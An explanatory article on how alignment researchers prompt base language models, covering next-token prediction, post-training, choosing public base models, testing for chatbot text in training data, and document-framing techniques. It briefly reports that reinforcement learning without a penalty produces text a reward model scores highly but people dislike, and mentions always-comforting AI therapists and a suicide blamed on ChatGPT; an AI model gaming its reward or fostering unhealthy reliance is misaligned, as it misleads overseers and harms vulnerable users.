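# Prompting Base Models: A Research Skill and the Simulator View It Produced

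## What a base model is and why researchers prompt one

A base model is a large language model that has completed only the first and usually longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. ChatGPT, Claude and the other systems most people know began as base models, and their developers then used further training, called post-training, to make them answer questions and follow instructions. Few users see base models, but some alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems behave as people intend, choose to work with them. Base models do not reliably follow instructions, so these researchers write the opening of a document and let the model continue it.

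### Predicting the next token

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a model that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. In the book's illustration, the model assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that" after the text "so long and thanks for".

"Word" is a simplification, because models work in tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one, often with the space before it attached. Common English words mostly take one token each, but words in other languages tend to take more. Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. Developers fix the list of tokens before training starts. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, and the five larger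 ones have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. At every step, each of those five models outputs about a quarter of a million probabilities that add up to one.

A short program turns this predictor into a writer. It draws one token at random, according to the probabilities, adds the token to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Suppose the first draw in the example gives "all". The model now computes a fresh distribution, in which "the" has 0.77 and "your" 0.17, and the program draws again. The text that a person supplies at the start is the prompt, and what the model produces after it is the continuation. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the steps:

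p(w₁, …, wₙ | prompt) = p(w₁ | prompt) × p(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × … × p(wₙ | prompt, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

So "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Because each draw is random, the same prompt produces different texts on different runs. The model conditions on its own output as well as the prompt, so an unusual word early on can change everything that follows. Sampling settings such as temperature, which makes likely tokens more or less dominant, change how tokens are drawn but not the model. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a prompt changes only the context and the activity inside the network, not the weights, which are the numbers set by training.

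Training those weights resembles a game that the mathematician Claude Shannon devised around 1950, in which a player guesses a hidden text piece by piece and hears the right answer after each mistake. In pretraining, the computer predicts the next token of a document, compares its prediction with the actual token, and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable next time. The *K2-Horizon* team trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific writing and text in many languages. The mix included about 10 trillion machine-generated tokens.

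Predicting text well requires many other skills. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a document that asks for 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution. A model cannot continue that solution correctly without some procedure for multiplying. The essay also includes a short story, partly written by the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A sensible continuation has to account for David's wish and the fact that Linda doesn't know about it.

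Base models can also identify who wrote a text. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes a test of the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. Given 143 words of a newer article by the writer's colleague Timothy B. Lee, the model named Lee as the author but did badly when it had to continue in his style. This was one trial with one author, but it suggests that a base model can infer more from a prompt than its continuation would show.

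### One question, two kinds of model

A bare question easily shows the difference between a base model and a chat model, which post-training has taught to answer as an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses the example "What is the capital of France?" A chat model answers that it is Paris, while a base model may continue the text with the same question about Germany, and then Italy.

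That is a reasonable prediction. On the web, such a question might appear in a geography quiz, followed by another question, or open a forum thread, followed by someone's reply. It might be the title of a page that contains little else but links and a footer. It might also be followed immediately by an answer. Six words are not enough to identify the document, so the model spreads its probability over all these possibilities, and a single run shows only one.

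Lambert also prints real output from a base model and a chat model made from it. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, an international convention on plant varieties, and finally a line of calendar boilerplate about the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, the chat model, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, and stopped. Both models gave the correct name, so the visible effect of post-training in this example was on what kind of text the model wrote and where it ended.

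A single output can mislead researchers about what a base model can do. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) compares GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, with InstructGPT, a post-trained version. When shown some code and asked what the list C was for, GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options and picked none. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, it wrote three more story assignments. The OpenAI researchers chose these prompts to make a point but did not select among the outputs. They also reported that GPT-3 answered the code question about half the time, so anyone who saw only the four options might have concluded that it could not read the code.

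The remedy is to write a prompt whose most likely continuation is an answer. Jurafsky and Martin explain that if the question about who wrote *The Origin of Species* is placed between "Q:" and "A:", "Charles" becomes a probable next word, since the training text is full of question-and-answer pages. Labelling the question as a user's and ending the prompt with "Assistant" works in the same way. Understanding AI reports that the base model then tends to finish the answer and write the user's next question as well, because it is predicting a transcript with two speakers.

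### What post-training adds

To get an assistant, developers don't rely on prompts alone but also train the base model, usually beginning with instruction tuning. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but the documents are example requests with good responses, and only the response tokens count towards the error. Lambert's book comes with an exercise small enough for readers to watch this happen. It trains the base version of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, on roughly ten thousand human-written examples and prints its responses to the same prompts every 50 steps. At first the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces broken speaker labels. After a few hundred steps, it gives short answers and stops. Changing a model's manner takes very little training compared with the trillions of tokens used to train the base model.

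Learning from human preferences comes next in the classic recipe. People read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. From many such comparisons, developers train a second model, the reward model, which gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The usual form makes the chance that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ depend only on the gap between the scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

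If the two responses have equal scores, the chance that the first is preferred is one half, and it approaches one as the first response's score rises above the second's. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to write responses that score well. Without a constraint, this process finds text that the reward model scores highly but people don't like, so developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training then maximises the average of r(x, y) minus β · KL(π ‖ π₀), where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model it started from, KL measures how far apart their probabilities are, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalised. The scores reflect the preferences of particular people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* used about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another on roughly 73% of comparisons.

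The newest training method is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as a math problem with a known answer or code that must pass a test. Developers using it don't need a model of human preferences. The Mellum 2 team chose this method, according to *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), because every task in its training set could be checked unambiguously, whereas errors in a learned reward model could have outweighed the useful training signal. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the subject, reports that developers often skip preference tuning for reasoning and agent work.

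Real pipelines are messier than this sequence. For its largest model, the *K2-Horizon* team trained five specialists by reinforcement learning, averaged their weights to make one model, and only then ran a final round of training on demonstrations. An earlier stage, called mid-training, used about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, some of it already laid out as assistant transcripts. Even the pretraining data contained instruction-following examples. "Base" has therefore become a matter of degree, and a base model from 2026 will probably answer a bare question more readily than GPT-3 did.

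Any chat model also has a chat template between it and the user. This is a small program that joins the messages of a conversation into a single string. Special tokens, which do not occur in ordinary text, mark where each message begins and ends and whether it comes from the system (the developer's standing instructions), the user or the assistant. The string ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues from there until it produces the marker that closes the turn, and the software shows the user the text between the two markers. A chat model is therefore still continuing a document, but the template fixes the kind of document, and a person using an ordinary chat window can write only the user's messages.

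### The first users and their claim

In 2020, GPT-3's early users had only a text box and a base model, and they learned by trial which openings produced which continuations. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, published a large collection of experiments with advice on prompting. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) gave prompting an early formal treatment in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*. They suggested that the solved examples people put into prompts often serve to locate a task the model has already learned. In September 2022, a writer known as janus published the essay *Simulators*, which describes a base model as a simulator that generates characters without being any one of them.

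ChatGPT appeared soon afterwards, and most people have known language models through assistants ever since. Scott Alexander, who discussed janus's essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten in early 2023, thought ChatGPT was no more advanced than its predecessors, only better at hiding how strange they were. He retells a story from janus about a user who asked GPT a question and got a poor answer. The user then asked how a super-smart AI would answer the same question, and got a good answer. According to janus, the first prompt had not called for a text containing a clever answer.

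In February 2026, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic argued that a base model can produce many characters and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. They do not claim the idea is original, and they credit janus among others.

People who prompt base models claim that the practice teaches alignment researchers things that using chat models does not. This is plausible because a chat user sees one character in one format, after training that rewarded a particular manner. Someone working with a base model sees a much wider range of behaviour and has to work out which features of the text produced it.

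The main reason for doubt is that people deploy post-trained models, and what holds for the base model may not hold for them. This was a small worry in 2022, when OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* put InstructGPT's extra training at under 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, and described it as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had. Lambert has long favoured a similar view, but now expects it to hold only where post-training is light. DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model, used about 5% of its compute for post-training, and the amount of post-training has grown a great deal since. *What Broke & Why* offers the partial reply that reinforcement learning cannot reward an attempt the model never makes, so what the base model can produce still limits where training can begin. It limits the end point less, since each round of training changes which attempts the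 model makes in the next.

Anthropic's interest shows that the practice produced ideas other researchers found useful, but it is not conclusive. Much of the evidence in Marks and colleagues' essay comes from experiments on post-trained models, which a researcher could run without prompting a base model. Alexander was enthusiastic on Astral Codex Ten, but he was unsure whether alignment researchers could learn anything from the simulator idea that they could not learn by thinking about agents directly. Better evidence would be a case where someone working with a base model predicted something about the deployed version that people who knew only the chat version did not, and a measurement then confirmed it.

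## Choosing a base model and checking what it has been trained on

To test a prediction about a deployed assistant, a researcher needs the base model behind it, but the developers of the best-known assistants do not publish theirs. Lambert (2026) notes in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, that Claude and GPT are available only through their companies' online services. Anthropic can print a story partly written by the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but readers cannot rerun the prompt. Outside researchers must use models with public weights, and many of these have already been trained on a good deal of assistant text.

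### Which base models are public

Lambert separates open weights, which anyone can download and run, from open source, which adds the training data and code. The largest base models mostly come as weights alone. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes base versions of both its V4 models. V4-Flash-Base has 284 billion parameters (weights), and V4-Pro-Base has 1.6 trillion. *Ling-2.6-1T-base* (2026), another large release, has a trillion. Few people use the DeepSeek base models. The company's download page shows about 11,900 downloads for V4-Flash-Base and 1.72 million for the chat version. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires.

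Research groups publish more, usually for smaller models. On November 30, 2026, the nonprofit institute Ai2 released five base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* lists the training data, the code and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training. Two days later, the European consortium OpenEuroLLM released Prelude 9B. According to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026), the release includes checkpoints, logs and the data for the main training phase. The consortium is still preparing the data for the final phase, which covers about two trillion of the ten trillion training tokens.

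Checkpoints let a researcher choose how much training a model has had. OpenEuroLLM labels each checkpoint with its training step. Every step uses 2,048 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 8.4 million tokens, so checkpoint 124,800 was trained on about 1.05 trillion tokens.

### Running the model and sending it plain text

Memory limits which models a researcher can run at home. Prelude's 9.1 billion parameters take two bytes each, so the weights fill 18.2 GB, which fits on a high-end consumer graphics card. Quantization reduces the memory needed by storing each weight less precisely. At four bits per weight, an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 4 GB. The instructions for socketteer's *loom*, a writing tool for language models, show how to run a quantized Llama 3 8B on a personal computer. Quantization also shifts the model's probabilities slightly, so the precision is worth recording in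 the notes.

Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. V4-Flash-Base uses 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters per token. This makes it faster but saves no memory, since the next token may need different parameters. At one byte per parameter, it needs about 284 GB of memory.

To use a model of that size, most researchers will rent either access to a hosted copy or the hardware to run it. Hosted access takes little setup, but the host decides which version to run, at what precision, and how many token probabilities to return. Renting the hardware and loading the weights oneself takes more work but leaves those choices to the researcher. A sensible routine is to debug the prompts and scripts on a small local model, then rent a large one for the actual study. If the small model fails at a task, it may simply be too weak.

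Either way, the researcher needs a raw text-completion interface, which passes the prompt to the model exactly as written. A chat interface first wraps the prompt in a chat template, so the model continues a transcript the researcher didn't mean to write. The sample code for Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-2.6B-Base*, a base model, has this problem because it puts the question "Who are you?" in a user message and applies a chat template. The sample for utter-project's *EuroLLM-9B-2512* is a better pattern. It starts a local server with vLLM, a program for running language models, and sends "Once upon a time," to the server's completions address. QSTN's *Guide*, written for a toolkit that runs surveys on language models, prints the exact string before sending it, which is a good habit.

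### What mid-training adds

Many developers still call a model a base model after mid-training, which *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines as any phase between pretraining and post-training. The data are typically more specialised than in pretraining and often include code, mathematics and text in the form of instructions, mixed with general text. Developers use this stage to improve mathematics, coding, reasoning and the handling of long documents (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, 2025). The term "mid-training" is recent and has no standard definition. *OctoThinker* (2025) repeats a report that it first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024.

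Ai2 publishes its training recipes. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a mid-training mix of 100 billion tokens, about one in seven of which came from instruction data or synthetic reasoning text. Flan, a collection of language tasks rewritten as instructions, made up 5% of the mix, and examples that Ai2 had used to instruction-tune its Tülu 3 chat models made up another 1.1%. At least 7.9% was synthetic reasoning text, including traces from Google's Gemini.

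The Tülu examples alone amount to 1.45 million documents. In the exercise from Lambert's book, about ten thousand examples made a small model respond like an assistant, but that training included no other text. The larger number therefore doesn't establish that Olmo 3 Base already behaves like a chat model.

A data recipe shows only what a model could have picked up, so a researcher has to run the model to see what it does. The same exercise started from OLMo 2 1B, which had already been through mid-training on 50 billion tokens sampled from a mix that included Flan. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) puts Flan's share of the full mix at 17 billion tokens. Yet the model rambled and produced broken speaker labels before its instruction tuning. Flan consists mostly of short tasks and answers, which may be too unlike a conversation to teach an assistant's manner.

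Undisclosed training data can also spoil studies unrelated to style. Lambert describes models that improved on benchmarks after reinforcement learning with random rewards, which should help only if the model has already trained on very similar problems. Lambert says such contamination confounded many early reinforcement learning studies that used Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 base models.

According to Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*, most "base" releases contain some instruction data, but TrueBase is an exception. Arcee saved this checkpoint after training on 10 trillion tokens, before adding any instruction data and before annealing, the late phase in which developers make progressively smaller changes to the weights. Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* gives the model's size as 398 billion parameters.

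TrueBase was trained partly on model-written text, however. The full run used 17 trillion tokens, and Arcee's data partner generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for it, largely by having models rephrase existing text. Only 7 trillion tokens came after the TrueBase checkpoint, so if the run used all the synthetic text once, more than a trillion synthetic tokens must have come before the checkpoint.

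Arcee also released *Trinity-Large-Base*, from the end of the same run. A difference between the two models could come from the instruction data, but also from the extra 7 trillion tokens, the annealing or the training on longer documents. The Ling-3.0 models allow a cleaner comparison, because their developers published checkpoints from before and after mid-training, both without annealing.

### Chatbot text in the training data

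Even a developer who adds no instruction data will collect some chatbot text from the web. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people have posted conversations with chatbots, published articles that chatbots wrote and discussed their habits. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats davinci-002, an OpenAI base model, as relatively "clean" because it is older. It says that training on other models' output cannot be ruled out for newer base models such as Llama and Mistral.

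An independent experimenter tried to find out what DeepSeek V3.1 Base had learned about assistants. This model is the earlier V3 base model with 840 billion more tokens of training for long documents, according to the announcement that thezvi quotes in *DeepSeek v3.1 Is Not Having a Moment*. The prompt was a single sentence stating that what follows is a conversation between a human and an AI, which was Claude-5, GPT-5 or Grok-5. According to the experimenter, the model's knowledge cutoff was July 2024, so it had to invent all three assistants. The experimenter sampled 50 continuations for each name, each up to 2,000 tokens long, at a temperature of 1.

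Many of the 150 continuations were incoherent, and a few turned into stories or extracts from papers about AI. The experimenter sorted the coherent chats into nine groups, including plain questions and answers, writing exercises, emotional support, role-play and talk about the AI's consciousness. The model usually began by filling in details. It treated the full stop after "Claude-5" as a decimal point and made up a version number, then often added a description in the style of a press release. One simulated Claude introduced itself with the real product's stock phrases. In some conversations, the "human" was clearly another chatbot.

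The experimenter took this last result to mean that the web contains a lot of text in which language models talk to each other. That is possible, but the result could also come from developers' synthetic conversations in which a model writes the user's part as well, or from the base model losing track of which speaker is which when it writes both.

The experiment is better evidence of how varied the chats were than of how common each kind was, because the experimenter picked the examples by hand and did not report how many chats fell into each group. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had labelled every conversation as aligned or misaligned, but the experimenter discarded the labels after finding some badly wrong. For example, Claude had labelled as aligned a conversation with an AI therapist that was always available and always comforting. The experimenter considered such therapists the most worrying pattern,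 especially after news that a family had blamed ChatGPT for a teenager's suicide, and wanted developers to filter such text out of pretraining data.

The prompt also called for an AI. The results show that DeepSeek V3.1 Base can write many kinds of assistant, as a good predictor of 2024 web text should. They don't measure how often an assistant appears in a document where it doesn't belong, which matters more for most studies.

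### A short test of how "base" a model is

A researcher can estimate that number in an afternoon with four kinds of opening, none of which mentions AI.

| Opening | Ordinary continuations | What counts as a slip |
|---|---|---|
| A news item with a place and date | More reporting, a quotation, the next headline | A bulleted summary, or a comment on the request |
| The first post of a forum thread | Replies of mixed length and quality, some off the topic | One complete, polite reply that closes with an offer of more help |
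| A bare question | An answer, more questions, a page footer | A refusal or disclaimer from an AI |
| A few lines of dialogue without speaker names | Two people who each want something | One speaker who only answers and assists |

The researcher writes about five versions of each opening, so that one odd phrase does not decide the result, then samples 50 continuations of each kind through the raw interface at a temperature of 1 and keeps them all. For each one, the researcher records separately whether it slips into assistant style, whether its writer claims to be a known chatbot such as ChatGPT, and whether it contains chat-template markers. A search for names and stock phrases will find the obvious cases. A person should read the rest, without knowing which model wrote them, because the automatic labels did so badly in the DeepSeek experiment.

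Two comparisons make the counts easier to interpret. Scoring real forum replies from before 2022 by the same rules shows how often helpful humans get mistaken for chatbots. Dating half the news items and threads 2019 and the other half 2025 shows whether the model associates chatbot prose with recent web pages. If slips occur only with the 2025 date, an earlier date in the prompt may be enough to avoid them.

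If there are almost no slips, the model is suitable for studies of style, fiction or the range of characters it can write. But even with no slips in 50 independent samples, the true rate could still be nearly 6%, since a model that slips 6% of the time has about a 5% chance of producing none in 50 samples (0.94^50 ≈ 0.05).

Slips in the dialogue are a serious problem for research on characters, because an apparent drift towards helpfulness may come from assistant data rather than from the story. Slips on the bare question alone matter less for this research, but they rule out the claim that the model learned to answer as an assistant without seeing any examples of one.

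A model that calls itself ChatGPT while writing a forum thread has almost certainly trained on chatbot text, but this doesn't show that its developer copied ChatGPT on purpose, because such text is all over the web. Template markers in ordinary prose are stronger evidence that the training data included formatted conversations. If earlier checkpoints are available, the researcher can repeat the test on them to see when these outputs first appear.

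### When an older or better-documented checkpoint is the better choice

Some claims can only be tested on a model that could not have been trained on chatbot text. For example, a high score from a 2026 base model doesn't show that a trait of assistants can arise from human writing alone. Pythia, a family of models from 2023 trained on text collected before ChatGPT, is a better choice, but its abilities are limited. Ai2 reports that the largest Pythia model scores around chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and can process at most 2,048 tokens. If Pythia doesn't show the trait, the reason may be that the model is too weak.

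For questions about where a behaviour comes from, a model's documentation matters more than its age. OLMo 2 comes in sizes up to 32 billion parameters, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists its full training data and thousands of intermediate checkpoints. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that takes a response from an OLMo chat model and finds training documents containing the same stretches of text. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it searches 4.6 trillion tokens. Much the same search would work on a base model's output. If OLMo 2 wrote a chatbot's disclaimer in the middle of a forum thread, a researcher could check whether the sentence appears in the web pages, the mid-training mix or neither. This check requires the training data, so it can't be done with DeepSeek's weights alone. A match would not prove that the document caused the output.

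## Writing a document for the model to continue

A raw interface accepts any text, so the hard part is choosing what to write. The usual method is document framing. The researcher decides exactly what the output should be, asks what real document would contain it, and writes that document up to the point where the output would begin. The next step, which is easy to skip, is to look for other plausible continuations and rewrite the document until few of them remain.

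An ambiguous prompt leaves the model's probability spread over several kinds of document, so Reynolds and McDonell recommend a prompt that is consistent with the wanted continuation and inconsistent with the unwanted ones.

The gain can be large even though the model knows nothing new. If d stands for a kind of document that the prompt might belong to, then

P(wanted output | prompt) = Σ P(d | prompt) × P(wanted output | prompt, d)

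where the sum runs over all the kinds. Suppose a bare question has a 20% chance of belonging to a page that answers it. Such pages give the wanted answer 90% of the time, and all other pages 5%. The total is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.22. A frame that raises the first figure from 20% to 90% lifts the total to about 0.82. These numbers are invented, and the network need not compute any such sum. But the formula separates two faults that can look alike in a single output: the model may be writing the wrong kind of document, or writing the right kind badly. A new frame mainly helps with the first.

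Early GPT-3 users had an easy way to test a prompt, which was to imagine it arriving by email from a stranger with no other context. If a reader might take it for a joke, spam or homework, some of the model's continuations will be written as if it were.

### Direct requests and proxies

In 2021, Reynolds and McDonell distinguished three ways to specify a task. Direct specification names the task, as in "translate French to English", or leaves a gap that only the result would fit. It relies on something the model has already learned, so it doesn't explain how to do the task. Specification by proxy uses a known person or familiar situation to stand for requirements that are hard to spell out. Demonstration, covered in the next section, gives solved examples.

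For a moral question, the researcher could list the criteria for a good answer or could have Mahatma Gandhi or Ayn Rand answer it. Either name implies a whole outlook, including parts the researcher may not want. A situation can also replace a list of criteria. A researcher who wants thorough, simple explanations and frank corrections could ask for these directly, but Reynolds and McDonell warn that this may produce a comic dialogue in which one speaker is always wrong and the other grows exasperated. They expect a conversation between a teacher and a student to be more stable, since readers already know how such conversations go. They base this advice on their experience with GPT-3 and report no measurements for it.

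Whether a prompt is direct or a proxy depends partly on the researcher's aim. A prompt for a passage by Tolkien is direct if the researcher wants Tolkien in particular. If any high fantasy would do, the prompt is a proxy, and details specific to Tolkien, such as hobbits, are a side effect.

### The translation prompt, version by version

The clearest worked example in Reynolds and McDonell starts with the line "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence. When this prompt failed, GPT-3 usually wrote another French sentence instead of a translation. Each later change to the prompt removes some of the reasons another French sentence might come next.

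| Change to the prompt | What it makes unlikely | What can still follow |
|---|---|---|
| None | Little | More French, as the next sentence of the passage |
| A line break after the French | French that runs on in the same paragraph | A second line of the passage |
| "Translate this French sentence to English" | A passage of several sentences | More French, since nothing marks where the sentence ends |
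| Quotation marks around the sentence | An unfinished sentence | More quoted French, as in a dialogue |
| The label "French:" before the sentence and "English:" on the line after it | Almost any French | A bad translation, or a blank to fill in |

Reynolds and McDonell think the labelled version leaves almost no room for anything but a translation, as does a second prompt in which a "masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase". But the labels "French:" and "English:" could easily appear on a worksheet, and with some prompts GPT-3 wrote blanks or underscores, as if a student were supposed to supply the answer. The sentence about the translator avoids this problem because it describes a translation already under way.

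Reynolds and McDonell tested both prompts with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. On the GPT-3 model Curie, OpenAI's prompt without examples scored 18.7, the prompt with labels scored 33.3, and the prompt praising the translator scored 32.9. On the smaller Babbage, the scores were 15.9, 23.5 and 26.5, in the same order. The labels account for most of the gain, and the praise may have helped only the smaller model. Reynolds and McDonell chose this single task because time and money were short, and they give no error bars.

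They also suspected that many of the low scores came from outputs that never attempted a translation. Scoring a test with and without such outputs is good practice for any prompt. They recommend it but did not do it here, so the share of the improvement that came from better translations is unknown.

### Sorting a list by posing as Python

A prompt can also change who, or what, seems to have produced the answer. janus found that GPT-3 sorted lists of numbers better when the prompt was written to look like output from Python's `list.sort()` than when it asked for a sorted list. A request might appear in an exercise, where a person sorts the list by hand and makes a mistake, whereas a computer's output should be correct.

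*Evaluate Codex accuracy on random list sorting task* (Aivean, 2021) gives one such prompt. It describes the function in a few lines of documentation, introduces a random list with "For example", and stops after `list.sort() =>`. The form is convincing at a glance, but a real Python session would not show a sorted list at that point, because `list.sort()` rearranges the list in place and returns nothing. `sorted()` does return the list, so using it would make the document more faithful.

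The advantage did not carry over to later models. In a rerun with 200 lists of ten numbers, OpenAI's davinci-002 sorted about 60% correctly with either prompt. The base version of Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B also showed no meaningful difference, and made mistakes only when the lists had about 40 numbers. Neither model is the GPT-3 that janus used, so the original result may well be right. A stronger model probably needs less help to recognise that the list should be sorted.

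Prompts can fail to transfer even between models of similar strength. The research group EleutherAI tested a set of sentiment classification prompts on three GPT-3 models and two open ones. How well a prompt worked on one model had essentially no correlation with how well it worked on another, so prompts need to be retested on each new model.

### Cues that identify the document

A few words can establish what a document is. A title gives the subject and usually the genre. A number in the title, as in "100 names for paintings", also shows how much text is still to come. A date limits what the writer can know, and a date before ChatGPT's release may reduce the amount of chatbot prose. An author's name implies a style and a set of opinions. GPT-3 could write a recognisable imitation of some bloggers from just "A new essay by" and a name. But Llama 3.1 405B recognised Timothy B. Lee and still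 failed to imitate him, so a name the model recognises is not always enough.

The best evidence on venue comes from Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. They trained two models with 1.6 billion parameters on the same kind of web text. One was trained on plain documents throughout, and the other had each document's web address above it for the first 90% of training, then plain documents for the rest. When they put invented addresses, such as one for a quiz site, above benchmark questions, the average score of the model trained with addresses rose from 56.7 to 57.2. The ordinary model's score barely changed, from 55.7 to 55.8.

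The address mattered more for tone than for benchmark scores. Each benchmark prompt already contained five solved examples, which may have left the address little to add. Gao and colleagues also sampled 4,096 texts from each model, and starting with Wikipedia's address made the output less toxic on average in both. The effect was larger in the model trained with addresses, but an ordinary base model can apparently also use a text's source as a cue to its tone. If a model's developers stripped the addresses from its training text, it is probably better to reproduce what a reader would see on the page, such as the masthead, byline and section headings.

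Formatting strongly constrains the next few lines. A "2." is likely to follow a paragraph numbered "1.", and a description of a cause is likely to follow the heading "Cause". Irrelevant details do harm because they also shape what follows. Human writers rarely mention a locked cupboard without a purpose, so if a researcher adds one for colour, the continuation may be about the cupboard.

### Where the prompt stops

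The last few characters of a prompt can greatly change the model's prediction. *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu et al., 2026) studies prompts that end partway through a token. After "natural language", a small Llama 3.2 model gives the word "processing" a probability of 0.788. If the prompt ends with "natural language processin", the probability of the missing "g" is only 0.002. In training, "processing" always appeared as a single token, so the separate pieces "process" and "in" look like the start of something else.

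Experienced users avoid ending a prompt with a space because, in most vocabularies, the space belongs to the start of the next word's token. A prompt that ends with a space therefore already contains part of that token. As published, the sorting prompt mistakenly ends with a space after the arrow.

English prompts are safe if they end with a complete word and no space, but other text is harder because a word or punctuation mark can end inside a token. Xu and colleagues found that 14% to 25% of word boundaries in Chinese fall inside a token, depending on the model. In six of the seven vocabularies they checked, more than half of all punctuation marks in code end inside a longer token. They then asked models to repeat a sentence or a piece of code that was already in the prompt, and supplied its beginning. When that beginning stopped inside a token, accuracy fell by 60% to 95%, and larger models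 did no better than small ones.

The simplest remedy is to move the end of the prompt back to the previous token boundary and let the model write the last piece again. Software can do this automatically through token healing, but the technique gave mixed results. A more exact method, which considers every sequence of tokens that could spell the prompt, raised accuracy on the repetition task to 100%. A researcher who works in Chinese or in code should at least print the tokens before attributing an error to the model. Blank lines are also worth checking, because many vocabularies store two line breaks as one token.

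### Errors invite more errors

Careless writing in a prompt is also a cue. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes a test of Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI trained further on code. Codex wrote buggier code when the prompt contained code with subtle bugs, such as an extra item in a count or a mistyped character, than when it contained clean code. This happened even when the prompt also included an instruction to write correct code.

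Codex could evidently write better code than it did after buggy prompts, since it had done so after clean ones. The Codex researchers doubted that buggy prompts were so unusual that they simply confused the model, because the public code on GitHub, where Codex got much of its training text, is full of such mistakes. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) offers the explanation that in such text, buggy code tends to be followed by more buggy code. Larger models wrote more correct code overall, but the gap between their results on clean and buggy prompts grew, since a better predictor picks up more from the mistakes.

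Newer evidence is less direct. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) reports that seven models, completing code at points where programmers had made mistakes before, produced about as many buggy completions as correct ones, and that 44.44% of the bugs were identical to the historical ones. But several of the seven were versions of ChatGPT, not base models, and the test used places where mistakes are common instead of planting mistakes in the prompt. The models may have been repeating bugs they had memorised.

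Early users gave similar advice about typos in prose, based on their experience. But a prompt's prose should only be as polished as the output needs to be. A forum thread without a single misspelling looks less like a forum thread, so a researcher who wants ordinary replies should leave some mistakes in.

A weak sentence that the model itself writes early in a long continuation can do the same damage, which is one reason to read the first paragraph of a bad output more closely than the last.

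### Reading a failed continuation

When a prompt fails, the output usually shows what other kind of document the prompt resembled. If the model writes more French instead of translating it, or adds three more quiz questions instead of answering the first, the prompt didn't show where the question ended. Adding a label, a closing mark or the first word of the answer usually fixes this.

A change of genre can be harder to spot, because the text may start well. When users prompted GPT-3 for literary parodies, it wrote a few good lines, then switched to one-line reviews of famous novels or fan fiction with a preface by its imaginary author. Writing the first two or three sentences of the parody solved the problem. When another prompt presented its poems as the work of an artificial intelligence, GPT-3 wrote the poems, then an explanation of neural networks and comments attributed to eminent researchers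 on why such systems would never be creative. A 2020 web page about AI poetry could plausibly contain all of these, so the remedy is to leave any mention of AI out of the prompt.

Sometimes the model ends the document instead of continuing it, producing either the end-of-text token at once or a footer and a list of related links. The prompt probably looked finished, so the researcher should make it visibly incomplete, for example by ending it with a numbered heading that has nothing under it.

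The strangest failures come from prompts that tell a story. In one early GPT-3 prompt, the narrator types a question into a machine called the Expert Generator, which searches for the person best qualified to answer it, "dead or alive, real or fictional". The model fills in what sort of expert the question needs and then a name. Fixed text introduces the expert, the narrator repeats the question, and the model writes what happens next.

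When asked why the sky is blue, GPT-3 chose Carl Sagan to answer, and his character correctly explained Rayleigh scattering. The next question was what f(f(3)) is if f(x) = x × x. The answer is 81. GPT-3 chose the mathematician John von Neumann, who "stared at me silently". The narrator asked again, adding that a child could answer, but von Neumann kept staring.

A story only has to continue, so a prompt framed as a story can lead to a genius who stays silent, even though the task requires an answer. In one run that Reynolds and McDonell print, the question was how to align advanced AI. The machine named Elon Musk, and the narrator spent a paragraph expressing surprise at the choice and listing Musk's companies.

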